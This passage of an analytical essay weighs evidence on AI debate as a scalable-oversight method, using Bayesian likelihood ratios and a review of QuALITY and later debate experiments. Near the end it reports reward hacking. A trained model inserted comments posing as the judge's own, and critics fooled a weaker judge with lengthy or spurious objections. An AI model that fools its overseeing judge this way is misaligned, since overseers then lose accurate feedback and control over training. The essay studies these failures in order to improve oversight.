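| The debaters were weak | People who know the story confirm that the honest debater used the best evidence |
| The judges were untrained | Judges reach a set score on practice debates |
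| The questions were unsound | Readers with the full text and no time limit agree on the answers |
| The expertise gap was too small | Unaided judges score far below readers with the full text |
| The sample was too small | Researchers calculate the number of verdicts they need for the smallest benefit they care about |

If an experiment passes these checks and debate still shows no benefit, debate's defenders can no longer dismiss the result on the easiest grounds. If the experiment fails a check, they can reasonably set the result aside, but they must then also set aside any success that the same flaw could have produced.

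The checks must also measure what they are meant to measure. Michael's *Empirical Progress on Debate* advises using debate once models are strong enough. Researchers can test this advice if they measure the debaters' strength separately, for example by how often the debaters find the decisive quote. If "strong enough" just means strong enough for debate to win, no result could count against the advice.

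When defenders blame a broken condition, they should predict what will happen once someone fixes it. The astronomers who blamed an unseen planet for the orbit of Uranus could say where to look for it. Similarly, anyone who blames rushed judges should predict how much debate will help judges who have more time. The baseline judges must get the extra time too, or the experiment may only show that people do better with more time. Defenders should also decide how many repairs they will try before they give up on the protocol, or at least on using it for that kind of task.

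Finally, researchers should say how likely they think success is. Michael wrote that his team had expected a clear difference between debate and consultancy with human debaters, which is why they made it their main comparison. That expectation is hard to reconcile with his list of reasons why the experiment could have missed a real benefit. Researchers can reasonably discount a failure if they expected the experiment to fail even with a good protocol, but not if they confidently expected it to succeed because the protocol is good.

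## When each result should change belief more

People who disagree about a failed experiment are sometimes judging different claims. A single failure can refute the claim that a protocol works on all relevant tasks. But no number of failures can refute the claim that some version of the protocol works on a particular task, because the next version might work. A single success can establish that second claim.

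The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the standard examples. Nobody can definitively show that "unicorns exist" is false, since someone who fails to see one in one place might still see one elsewhere. Nor can anyone conclusively verify that all swans are white. But one observation can settle a claim of each kind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013), observing a black swan proves that black swans exist and refutes the claim that no swan is black.

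In their sandwiching paper, Bowman and colleagues wanted non-experts to succeed on the first attempt "across a wide range of tasks with increasingly capable models", which is close to a universal claim. But their outer loop tests an existential claim, that at least one protocol of a given type is good enough for one task. If one protocol fails, that is evidence against the universal claim, but it hardly affects the existential one while researchers have other versions to try.

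People who emphasize failures are usually thinking of a developer who must rely on a protocol for everything a powerful system does, while people who emphasize successes are usually thinking of researchers looking for a version of the protocol worth developing. The two groups could therefore agree about every detail of an experiment and still disagree about whether it shows that debate "works".

Both could easily be right, because a protocol may help with some things and not others. Recchia and colleagues note that other research on collaboration between people and AI has found that the benefits depend heavily on the task. They can even vary within a task. In the 2022 sandwiching experiment, participants found the assistant more helpful for factual questions about a story than for questions of interpretation, where it was more likely to invent things.

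### Why one result is rarely decisive

The psychologist Jason Mitchell took the existential argument much further in *On the evidentiary emptiness of failed replications* (2014). He argued that researchers learn nothing useful when they repeat a published experiment and don't find the effect. So many things can go wrong in an experiment that, in his view, a mistake is always the most likely explanation for a failure. He had once, for example, analysed a dozen copies of the same brain images instead of each participant's own. Because a success has occurred despite all these hazards, he thought it outweighed any number of failures, just as one black swan outweighs any number of white ones.

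But it is much easier to see a swan's colour than to tell whether an experiment has found a real effect. Esarey (2014), in *What does a failed replication really mean?*, pointed out that Mitchell allowed for several explanations of a failure but only one of a success. An apparent success can also come from chance, or from researchers making convenient choices in their analysis, perhaps without realizing it. Esarey's example was cold fusion, which one team reported and several others tried hard to reproduce but could not. Their failures showed that the original experiment was flawed.

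A blog reply, *Jason Mitchell's essay* (2014), objects more generally that any new result should change our beliefs by some amount, which we can calculate using probability theory. That amount depends partly on how likely errors are in the original experiment and in the attempt to repeat it.

### Comparing the two likelihood ratios

A method is sound here if it would work in the target setting and unsound if it would not. Let *a* be the chance that a sound method succeeds in a laboratory experiment, and *b* the chance that an unsound one does. In a useful experiment, *a* is greater than *b*.

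The likelihood ratio of a result is how many times more probable the result is if the method is sound than if it is unsound. For a success, this is *a*/*b*. For a failure, it is (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). We update our belief by multiplying our earlier odds that the method is sound by this ratio. If we started at even odds and the ratio is 3, the odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

A success multiplies the odds by a number above 1, and a failure multiplies them by a number below 1, which is the same as dividing them by (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*). Multiplying the odds by four and dividing them by four are shifts of equal size on a logarithmic scale, so the natural way to compare two results is by how far they shift the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. Failure shifts the log-odds more than success under the following condition:

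1. Failure must divide the odds by more than success multiplies them, so (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*) > *a*/*b*.
2. Multiplying both sides by *b*(1 − *a*) gives *b*(1 − *b*) > *a*(1 − *a*).
3. Rearranging gives *a*² − *b*² > *a* − *b*, and the left side equals (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*).
4. Because *a* is greater than *b*, we can divide both sides by *a* − *b*, which leaves *a* + *b* > 1.

The condition is equivalent to *b* > 1 − *a*, which means that unsound methods pass more often than sound methods fail. A failure is therefore more informative when false passes are more common than false failures, and a success is more informative when false failures are more common.

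Universal and existential claims are the extreme cases. If a protocol works on all relevant tasks, it will pass every flawless test, so *a* is 1 and a single failure reduces the odds of the universal claim to zero. If no version of a protocol works on a task, every version will fail a flawless test, so *b* is 0 and a single success makes the existential claim certain. Real experiments are never flawless, so their results only make these claims more or less probable.

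Doctors use the same reasoning for medical tests. A test's sensitivity is the chance of a positive result when the patient has the disease, which corresponds to *a*. Its specificity is the chance of a negative result when the patient does not have the disease, which corresponds to 1 − *b*. Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues (2019), in *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing*, discuss two mnemonics: a negative result on a sensitive test rules a disease out, and a positive result on a specific test rules it in. The condition *a* + *b* > 1 means that the test is more sensitive than specific.

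*Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation* used such a test to check what doctors knew. The test had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 50%, so its likelihood ratios were 1.8 for a positive result and 0.2 for a negative one. The doctors had to say whether it was more useful for ruling the disease in or out. It is more useful for ruling the disease out, because a positive result less than doubles the odds of disease while a negative result divides them by five.

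Baeyens and colleagues consider sensitivity and specificity incomplete, because a doctor needs to know how likely the disease is given the test result, which also depends on how likely it was before the test. *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* makes the same point about laboratory research, which it treats as a diagnostic test of ideas for treating patients. The share of these ideas that are true is very low for Alzheimer's disease, where researchers have few well-developed hypotheses, and probably higher for haemophilia, whose causes they understand well. Nobody knows the corresponding share for oversight protocols, because none has yet been tried in the target setting.

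### From even odds

Suppose a sound method has a 95% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and an unsound one has a 60% chance. These illustrative numbers reflect the view that an analogue task is easier than the target setting, so nearly every sound method passes and many unsound ones do too.

Someone who starts at even odds should raise their belief that the method is sound to about 61% after a success, or 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), and lower it to about 11% after a failure, or 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40). A success multiplies the odds by about 1.6 and a failure divides them by 8, so it would take five independent successes to outweigh one failure.

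Failure moves belief further in this example because it is less likely, with an overall chance of 22.5% against 77.5% for success. The two final beliefs average exactly 50% when weighted by these chances, the same as the starting belief. The average must always equal the starting belief, because anyone who expected the experiment to make them more confident on average should already be more confident.

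For the same reason, successes can't count in a method's favour if failures are entirely irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a psychiatrist who takes a child's report of abuse as evidence that the father is guilty, but also takes the lack of a report as evidence of guilt, on the theory that violence has frightened the child into silence. If the report makes guilt more likely, its absence must make guilt less likely. A failed experiment has a likelihood ratio of 1 only when *a* equals *b*, and then a success is not evidence either. So Mitchell could argue that failures are very weak evidence, but not that they are no evidence.

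How we measure the change can also affect which result seems more important. Suppose *a* is 90%, *b* is 30% and a sceptic starts with a belief of 10%. Success multiplies the odds by three and failure divides them by seven, so failure shifts the log-odds more. But success raises the sceptic's belief by 15 percentage points, to 25%, while failure lowers it by only about eight, to just under 2%. Philosophers have proposed several measures of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and some of their arguments depend on which one they choose. Log-odds are more useful here because the shift depends only on the experiment, not on what the reader believed beforehand.

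### The same experiment can answer two questions differently

A 60% chance that an unsound method will pass may look far too high to people used to significance tests. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% false positive rate and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. These add up to 0.85, less than 1, so a success should be more informative than a failure. A success multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 16, while a failure divides them by 4.75.

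But these figures concern whether the method really helps on the analogue task, and an unsound method can do that too. Suppose every sound method helps on the task, and so do 60% of unsound ones. In the same experiment, a sound method has an 80% chance of passing and an unsound one has a 50% chance. Nearly all of the unsound methods that pass are ones that do help on the task. Now *a* + *b* is 1.3, so a failure is more informative. It divides the odds that the method is sound by 2.5, while a success multiplies them by only 1.6.

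In the same experiment, a success can therefore be more informative about whether the protocol helps today, and a failure more informative about whether it will help in the future. This explains much of the disagreement between the two camps. The people who ran an experiment want to know whether the protocol helped their judges, while people worried about superhuman systems want to know whether it will help anyone later.

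### Flaws that force failure and artefacts that force success

The calculation from even odds assumed that experiments usually go as planned. Defenders of failed protocols dispute this because an experiment relies on many assumptions about its judges, debaters and questions. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an execution flaw that makes the experiment fail, and that the flaw is equally likely whether or not the method is sound. This halves the chance of success, to 47.5% for a sound method and 30% for an unsound one.

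A success still raises belief to 61%, because halving both chances of success leaves their ratio unchanged. An experiment that succeeded cannot have had the flaw. But a failure now lowers belief only to 43%, because the flaw could easily have caused it.

An experiment can also contain an artefact, a feature that makes any method look good. For example, the judges might be able to guess the right answer from its wording. Suppose there is a 50% chance, again equal in both cases, of an artefact that guarantees success. The chances of success then rise to 97.5% and 80%. A success now raises belief only to 55%, but a failure still lowers it to 11%, because an experiment with the artefact could not have failed.

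| Experiment | Chance of success, sound method | Chance of success, unsound method | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw or artefact | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| 50% chance of a flaw that forces failure | 47.5% | 30% | 61% | 43% |
| 50% chance of an artefact that forces success | 97.5% | 80% | 55% | 11% |

So defenders are right that sloppy execution weakens the evidence from failures but not from successes, and critics can say that artefacts do the reverse. In this example, success becomes the more informative result once the chance of a flaw exceeds about 35%, because *a* + *b* then falls below 1.

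The 43% is an average of two cases, weighted by how common they are. The flaw would cause about 82% of all failures. If we knew that the flaw had caused a failure, belief would stay at 50%, and if we knew that something else had, belief would fall to 11%. If researchers can find out whether the flaw caused a failure, they can recover some of the information that the flaw would otherwise destroy.

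If researchers can't tell whether the method or the experiment caused a failure, they have to divide the blame between them. *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) criticizes the standard way of doing this with probabilities for begging the question against people who think the problem has no solution. A similar worry applies here, because we could divide the blame only by assuming a 50% chance that the experiment was flawed. A determined defender of the method might assume 90%, in which case a failure would lower belief only to 49%. The calculation doesn't settle who is right, but to use it the defender has to commit to a number, which other people can compare with how often such flaws occur.

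### When several experiments fail

Repeated failures should lower belief in an effect if they are independent. Mitchell argued that they achieve nothing, because more white swans don't make black swans any less likely to exist. But even if each experiment has a 50% chance of a flaw, every failure divides the odds that the effect is real by about 1.3, so five failures reduce belief from 50% to about 19%. That is why failures by several teams could discredit cold fusion even though any one team might have made a mistake.

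A second failure may not lower belief further if it shares a cause with the first. Suppose two experiments use the same badly trained judges, so the flaw affects both or neither. The first failure lowers belief that the method is sound to 43%, but the second raises it slightly, to 46%. Without the flaw, sound and unsound methods alike would rarely fail twice, so two failures suggest that something is wrong with the judges. Repeating the experiment with new judges would be far more informative than repeating it with the old ones.

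The same caution applies to successes. In the example without flaws, five successes outweigh one failure only if each gave an unsound method a separate chance to fail. If all five use stories, and an artefact makes every debate about a story look good, together they provide little more evidence than one success.

### Three questions for the experimental record

Whether failure or success is more informative thus depends on empirical facts about experiments, such as how often sound methods fail through poor execution. Esarey simulated researchers with a slight bias towards finding nothing as they tried to replicate findings that were all true and fairly large. About 30% of the attempts failed. Mitchell gave a historical example from the study of unconscious prejudice. By his account, early experiments were inconsistent, and some researchers could not reproduce their own findings until they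 had better methods, such as the Implicit Association Test.

For oversight, the best evidence of how common false failures are would come from repairing failed experiments. If the same protocol usually succeeds once the judges have more time or the debaters argue better, false failures are common. We would also want to know whether sound methods are harder to carry out than unsound ones. If a sound but sophisticated protocol has a 50% chance of poor execution and an unsound, crude one only 20%, their chances of success in our example become 47.5% and 48%. Either result would then be almost no evidence of whether the method is sound.

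We also need to know *b*, how often unsound methods pass. The false positive rate of a significance test only partly determines this, because an unsound method may really help with today's models. Design choices can also make a pass more or less likely, as the excluded participants and the order of the questions did in the 2022 sandwiching experiment. To estimate *b* directly, researchers could test protocols they have good reason to consider unsound and count how many pass. Otherwise, they can check whether early successes hold up as models get stronger.

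Finally, a failure should lower belief more if its cause would persist in stronger systems. The example with the execution flaw assumed that the flaw was equally common among sound and unsound methods. This is reasonable for a flaw such as a tired judge, but not for an obstacle that would also be present in the target setting, because a method that cannot overcome it is unsound by definition. Suppose the obstacle has a 50% chance of stopping an unsound method in the laboratory but only a 10% chance of stopping a sound one. A failure would then lower belief to about 17%, compared with 43% for an ordinary flaw, even though poor execution and a lasting obstacle might produce identical scores.

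*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* offers one way to judge which failures will last. In its model, a system's skill at an oversight game stays flat while its general ability is too low to play the game properly, rises with ability over a middle range, and flattens again once there is little left to improve. If a debate fails because the debaters are in the lower flat range, better models may fix the problem, but early tests could miss this because small improvements in the models would make no difference. A failure that remains as the debaters move through the middle range is harder to blame on their weakness.

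## What happened when failed debate experiments were done better

Between 2022 and 2024, several groups tested debate on QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories that Bowman and colleagues also used for sandwiching. Debate did not help judges in the first two experiments, but it helped them a lot in most of the later ones. If the later researchers succeeded because they ran the same test better, false failures are common, and a failed experiment is weak evidence against a protocol. But they also changed the test itself, and some of their changes would favour debate however well anyone ran the experiment.

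The AI systems in these experiments are several generations old, so the scores don't show what debate can do today. The experiments are still useful because debate failed in some and succeeded in others on the same set of questions.

### Two failures with skilled writers

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) reported the one-turn experiment that Bowman had called a small negative result. They hired 14 experienced writers from 112 applicants. For each question, the writers wrote an argument of up to 500 characters for the right answer and another for a wrong one, each with up to three quotes from the story. They earned a 10-cent bonus for each judge they persuaded of a right answer and a 50-cent bonus for each judge they persuaded of a wrong one.

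The judges were 194 people who had passed a reading test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. In one condition they saw only the story. In another they also saw the writers' quotes, and in the last they saw the quotes and the arguments.

Parrish and colleagues reported accuracy separately for three groups of questions, which differed in how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. On the largest group, which held about half of the questions, judges scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotes and 71.7% with quotes and arguments. On the other two groups, adding arguments to the quotes lowered accuracy by 2.8 and 4.6 percentage points. Parrish and colleagues gave no confidence intervals for these figures and concluded that the arguments had no clear effect.

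A small sample can't explain this result. The released data cover 1,472 questions, and three people judged each question in each condition, for about 4,400 verdicts per condition. That should be enough to detect a five-point gain, even though verdicts on the same question are not fully independent.

The 90-second limit is a better explanation for the failure, but still a weak one. In a pilot, the researchers tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found almost no difference. The typical judge who saw arguments answered after 57 seconds. Still, the researchers paid by the task, so judges had a reason to hurry, and even two minutes is too short to read 5,000 words. Also, 21 of the 91 judges who answered a survey said they had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them because they were too misleading.

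Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because they did not respond to each other. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), where professional writers wrote a counterargument to each original argument. They also kept only the better half of their 32 pilot judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment.

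Judges could now abstain. The scoring at first made it worth abstaining unless they were at least 60% sure of an answer, and the researchers later raised this threshold to 75%. These were the results after judges had seen the counterarguments:

| Abstain unless | What judges saw besides the story | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | Quotes | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
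| 60% sure | Quotes and arguments | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |
| 75% sure | Quotes | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| 75% sure | Quotes and arguments | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

The arguments again had no significant effect. Under the stricter rule, judges who gave an answer were right 83% of the time whether or not they had seen arguments. Poor writing doesn't seem to be the reason, because raters scored a sample of the arguments above seven out of ten on average and preferred the arguments for the right answers.

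This experiment was a fair attempt to fix the earlier one, but it also failed. The researchers had blamed the earlier failure on the lack of a reply, so they added one, along with better judges and more time. With only 16 judges, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but the results don't favour debate even slightly.

Both experiments were demanding tests of debate, however, because the judges in the comparison group already had the quotes that the writers had picked for each side. The researchers were therefore measuring only what the arguments added to the quotes. If finding good quotes counts as part of a debater's job, debate should instead be compared with the story alone, which one-turn debate beat by 1.0 to 5.2 points, depending on the group of questions.

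### A success with the story hidden

Parrish and colleagues concluded from the two-turn result that debate was not a helpful format for reading comprehension. A year later, Michael and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier experiments, reported that debate helped judges answer questions from the same set.

The researchers recruited 19 people to debate and judge, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. Judges could not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and the quotes they chose to reveal. As in consultancy, judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. The average debate lasted 2.7 rounds. The researchers used only hard questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader with unlimited time got right.

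Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 21 points, so debate probably had an advantage, but its size is very uncertain. The comparison was also not fully controlled, because the researchers collected debates from February to August 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, and the mix of debaters changed over those months. They ran checks to allow for this, but random assignment would have been more convincing.

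Debate's advantage over an unaided judge is much clearer. In 91% of debates, judges began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so they would probably have scored about 50% alone. That would make the gain from debate around 34 points instead of 10.

The same paper includes a more direct test of execution, in which GPT-4 replaced the human experts in debates and consultancies. Judges were right in 78% of the 87 debates and 80% of the 76 consultancies. With human experts, accuracy was six points higher in debate and six points lower in consultancy, so debate led by ten points instead of trailing by two.

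GPT-4 was a weak debater and, as a consultant, was bad at misleading judges. In debates it revealed about 127 characters of new quotation per round, compared with 362 for people, and 35% of what it quoted was repetition. When a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 60% for a human consultant. Using better debaters can therefore turn a null result into a success partly by lowering judges' accuracy in the consultancy baseline.

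That is a legitimate reason to prefer debate if future systems will be skilled liars, but it doesn't mean that judges learned much more from the better debates. The shift could also be due to chance, which would produce a shift of this size about one time in eight even if the debaters' skill made no difference to debate's advantage.

### Training the debaters and the judge

In a 2023 progress update, Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic described the results of testing the same kind of hidden-story debate with versions of Claude 2 as debaters and judge. Earlier models had struggled to respond to their opponents, so each debater wrote a single opening argument without seeing the other's. The baseline was a "blind" judge, a model that saw only the question and the two answers.

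Radhakrishnan trained the debater through self-play, in which a model competes against a copy of itself. Reinforcement learning rewarded each argument according to how strongly it made the judge favour the answer it defended. He trained the judge separately by showing it debates together with the right answers, and he trained the blind judge on the same questions. He then tested the models on 500 questions that he had left out of training:

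| Training steps | Judge with debate (%) | Blind judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1 | 67.2 |
| 25 | 74.7 | 66.0 |
| 50 | 77.7 | 67.0 |

The debates helped even before training, and the gap then grew from 5.9 to 10.7 points. The update gives no measure of uncertainty. With 500 questions, the margin of error on a single score is about four points, though comparisons between judges on the same questions should be more precise.

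The improvement seems to have come from training the judge. Radhakrishnan averaged the results for each version of the judge over debaters of different strengths. He found no strong effect of the debaters' strength, but he thought this probably reflected the limits of current models and did not count heavily against debate.

Khan and colleagues later found a larger benefit from debate. They didn't train their debaters, but they made them more persuasive by generating several candidate arguments and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. Their human judges scored 88% with debate and 60% without help, and their model judges scored 76% and 48%. They also found that more persuasive advisers made debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Together, these results are good evidence that weak debaters caused the null result with GPT-4.

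*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then provided evidence that training itself could have this effect. The researchers again hid the stories from the judge, which they had trained to give realistic probabilities. They trained the debaters over several turns with a variant of direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to prefer the better of two outputs. The judge became more accurate as the debaters learned to win. The researchers reported this as the first demonstration of its kind.

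### How much of the reversal was better execution

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | What judges saw | Turns per debater | Baseline | With debate (%) | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn, largest group of questions | Story for 90 seconds, quotes, arguments | 1 | Story and quotes | 71.7 | 73.3 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns, 60% rule | Story for up to 5 minutes, quotes, arguments | 2 | Story and quotes | 72.2 | 74.8 |
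| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Quotes and arguments | 3.8 on average | Consultancy | 78 | 80 |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotes and arguments | 2.7 on average | Consultancy | 84 | 74 |
| Anthropic, after training | Quotes and arguments | 1 | Question and answers only | 77.7 | 67.0 |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quotes and arguments | 3 | Question and answers only | 88 | 60 |

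The number of turns cannot be the main explanation, because Radhakrishnan's debaters succeeded with one turn each and Parrish's failed with two. More time made no visible difference either, at least up to five minutes. Letting judges ask questions may have helped Michael's human judges, but it does not seem essential. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* added this to experiments with model judges and found no significant effect on accuracy.

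In all the successes, the judge could not read the story. According to the same paper, debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the text, which suggests that some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than from helping judges evaluate it. When the story is hidden, a judge who hears only a dishonest consultant may never see the decisive quote, but a second debater can supply it. Parrish's judges already had quotes for both sides, so the arguments could add less.

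Access to the story was not clearly a flaw in the early experiments, because it did not make the expertise gap especially small. With the story alone, judges scored 68% on the largest group of questions, while readers with no time limit answer about 90% correctly, so debate could have raised judges' scores by more than 20 points.

Parrish's judges had the relevant information but not enough time to work through it, whereas Michael's judges lacked the information. Overseers of advanced AI could face either problem. A model may have access to a file that nobody else has opened, or it may present a long proof that people can read but not follow. The successes on hidden stories are evidence that debate helps when judges lack information, but they do little to weaken the negative results for judges who have the information and can't work through it.

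Better execution only partly explains the reversal. Poor execution is the best explanation of the null result with GPT-4, since the researchers kept the same question set and hidden text and had separate evidence that the debaters were poor. It explains the two null results with human writers much less well. In those cases the experimenters fixed the most obvious faults and saw no improvement, and later researchers succeeded only after hiding the story and changing the baseline.

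A cleaner test would hide the story and give one group of judges both sides' quotes without the arguments. If those judges did as well as judges who saw the full debate, the later successes would be due to finding evidence, while better results with the full debate would suggest that the arguments mattered more. Michael and colleagues did not include this comparison, although Parrish's experiments had already shown how much quotes could help judges.

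### Tasks with nothing hidden

The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues give a better idea of how much hidden information matters, because they used similar protocols on many kinds of task. Language models played both the debaters and the judge. In some tasks, the judge answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read. In others, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, the judge could see the whole problem but was a weaker model than the debaters.

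Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer. But debate did clearly better than a judge answering alone only on the reading tasks with hidden text. On the other tasks the results were mixed, and debate had little or no advantage.

Whether debate succeeded on those other tasks thus depends on the baseline. Kenton and colleagues themselves considered consultancy a weak baseline, and beating it may only mean that the second debater has undone the damage done by a dishonest consultant. Direct answering is harder to beat and more relevant to someone deciding whether debate is worth using, because the judge would otherwise answer directly.

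Some results beyond the average scores were encouraging for debate. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant or debater choose which answer to defend, judges accepted the wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy. Stronger debaters also made judges more accurate, though the effect was smaller than in earlier studies.

Kenton and colleagues suggested two reasons why their experiment could have underestimated debate. The judges weren't trained in debate, and the debaters were only following a prompt, which made them a poor substitute for models trained to win. These are better reasons to doubt the result than a general complaint about execution, because other researchers can test them by training the judges or the debaters.

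*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) describes one version of the scalable oversight problem as the search for a training method that favours honesty. This implies an objection to studies that report only a judge's accuracy. Developers who use a protocol for training need to know whether it rewards an honest system more than a dishonest one, including after the system has learned what the judge likes.

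In the QuALITY experiments with assigned answers, the advantage of honesty can be calculated from the judge's accuracy. If an honest adviser wins with probability *h* and a dishonest one with probability *d*, and each case is equally common, the judge's accuracy, *A*, is the average of *h* and 1 − *d*. The advantage of honesty, *h* − *d*, is therefore 2*A* − 1. Michael's 74% accuracy for consultancy corresponds to an advantage of 48 percentage points, and the 84% for debate to 68.

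The relationship no longer holds when a system chooses its own answers, because it may lie mainly on questions where it expects not to be caught. The relationship also describes only the advisers in that experiment. A judge who is right 84% of the time may do much worse once advisers have learned through training which arguments fool the judge most reliably. To find out, researchers have to train a system on the judge's verdicts and see whether its answers get better or worse.

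### What newer experiments have added

Researchers have since tried debate with stronger models, trained debaters and larger groups of human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate beat consultancy for human judges and for every kind of model judge tested. Accuracy was highest, at 78.5%, when the researchers gave model judges human personas and the debaters knew those personas. This supports the earlier finding that debate beats consultancy, but not the harder claim that judges do better with debate than unaided.

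#### Stronger models without training

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* is closer to the disputed part of Kenton's 2024 results. The judge could see everything, including the proposed answer, and the researchers prompted the models instead of training them. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model acted as a critic and agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was right.

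The baseline was open consultancy, which had no critic. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

| Task | Debater / judge | Gain over consultancy (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | < 0.001 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | < 0.01 |
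| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | < 0.01 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 0.23 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 0.93 |

So debate can help even when nothing is hidden, but it does not always do so. The researchers found that the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones in the three successful pairs, but not in the two pairs with null results. The judges in those two pairs also did less of their own checking once they had a critic. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict in consultancy, it had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of the reviewed cases. With a critic present, this fell to 16–31%.

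The explanation is plausible and rests on more than the final scores. But the researchers came up with it after seeing the results, which covered only five pairs, and they consider it a hypothesis. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an update to an earlier post, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added a mathematics task and described the pattern more simply. They now think debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of ability.

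They also found that poor execution can exaggerate a success. When they gave the Qwen3.5-35B judge simpler instructions, debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. The judge did about as well with debate as before but better with consultancy, so the original instructions had been lowering the baseline. The usual argument that sloppy experiments hide real benefits assumes that the sloppiness affects both conditions equally or hurts the protocol more, which wasn't the case here.

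#### Trained debaters

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence about training. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, answers are rated by a model instead of a person. Reward hacking occurs when the trained model learns to exploit the rater's mistakes instead of improving its answers.

The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style math problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and received a higher reward the more often the judge accepted it. In debate, a critic drawn from the same model argued against the solution before the judge decided, and training improved both roles together. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

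With debate, the model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, but the difference grew as training continued. The baseline model learned tricks such as inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed close to its peak, which is useful in practice because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

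The experiment also includes a clear failure that better execution fixed. In early runs, the critic learned to write longer and longer objections. The judge was biased towards length, so the critic soon won almost every debate. The researchers then set word limits on critiques, ranging from 50 to 150 words across runs, and training became stable. They expect debate training with current models to produce critics that hack the judge unless developers restrict the critics in some way.

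Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with less success. According to the Google researchers, Wells's model became better at mathematics, but its critic still learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. The Google team points out that this model had largely mastered its easier problems before training began. That may be why the results differ, but nobody has shown that harder problems would remove the spurious objections.

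An additional turn also helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to very short answers. Debate with a single critique became much less reliable with this judge, but letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger judge. The reply had made no difference with the stronger judge. More turns can therefore help a failing debate under some conditions, although they didn't help in Parrish's experiment.

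#### Human judges

Carro and colleagues tested debate with human judges, without hiding any text, on questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. The judges first answered alone, so the rise in their accuracy after debate is in effect a comparison with direct answering. They appear to have gained from debate, while Kenton's 2024 model judges mostly had not.

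The p-value overstates how secure the result is. The judges who saw debates started well below the 50% accuracy they would have got by guessing, partly because the researchers deliberately included many people with mistaken beliefs about the topic. These judges therefore had more errors to correct than the consultancy judges, who started close to 50%.

The percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies. Judges' final answers were about nine percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −6 to 24. The experiment shows that these judges improved after a debate, but it doesn't establish that debate left them more accurate than consultancy would have.

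Carro and colleagues also asked models to judge, and the results look mixed, much like those from 2024. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a decline that was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Better debaters alone have not made debate reliable for model judges that can already answer most of the questions.

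### The null results that remain

Weak debaters were a cause of failure, and the null result with GPT-4 did not last. Anyone who sees debate fail with poorly prompted models should therefore assume a high chance of an execution flaw. The 50% chance used in the earlier example now seems reasonable for experiments of this kind, and there it meant that a failure lowered belief only from 50% to 43%.

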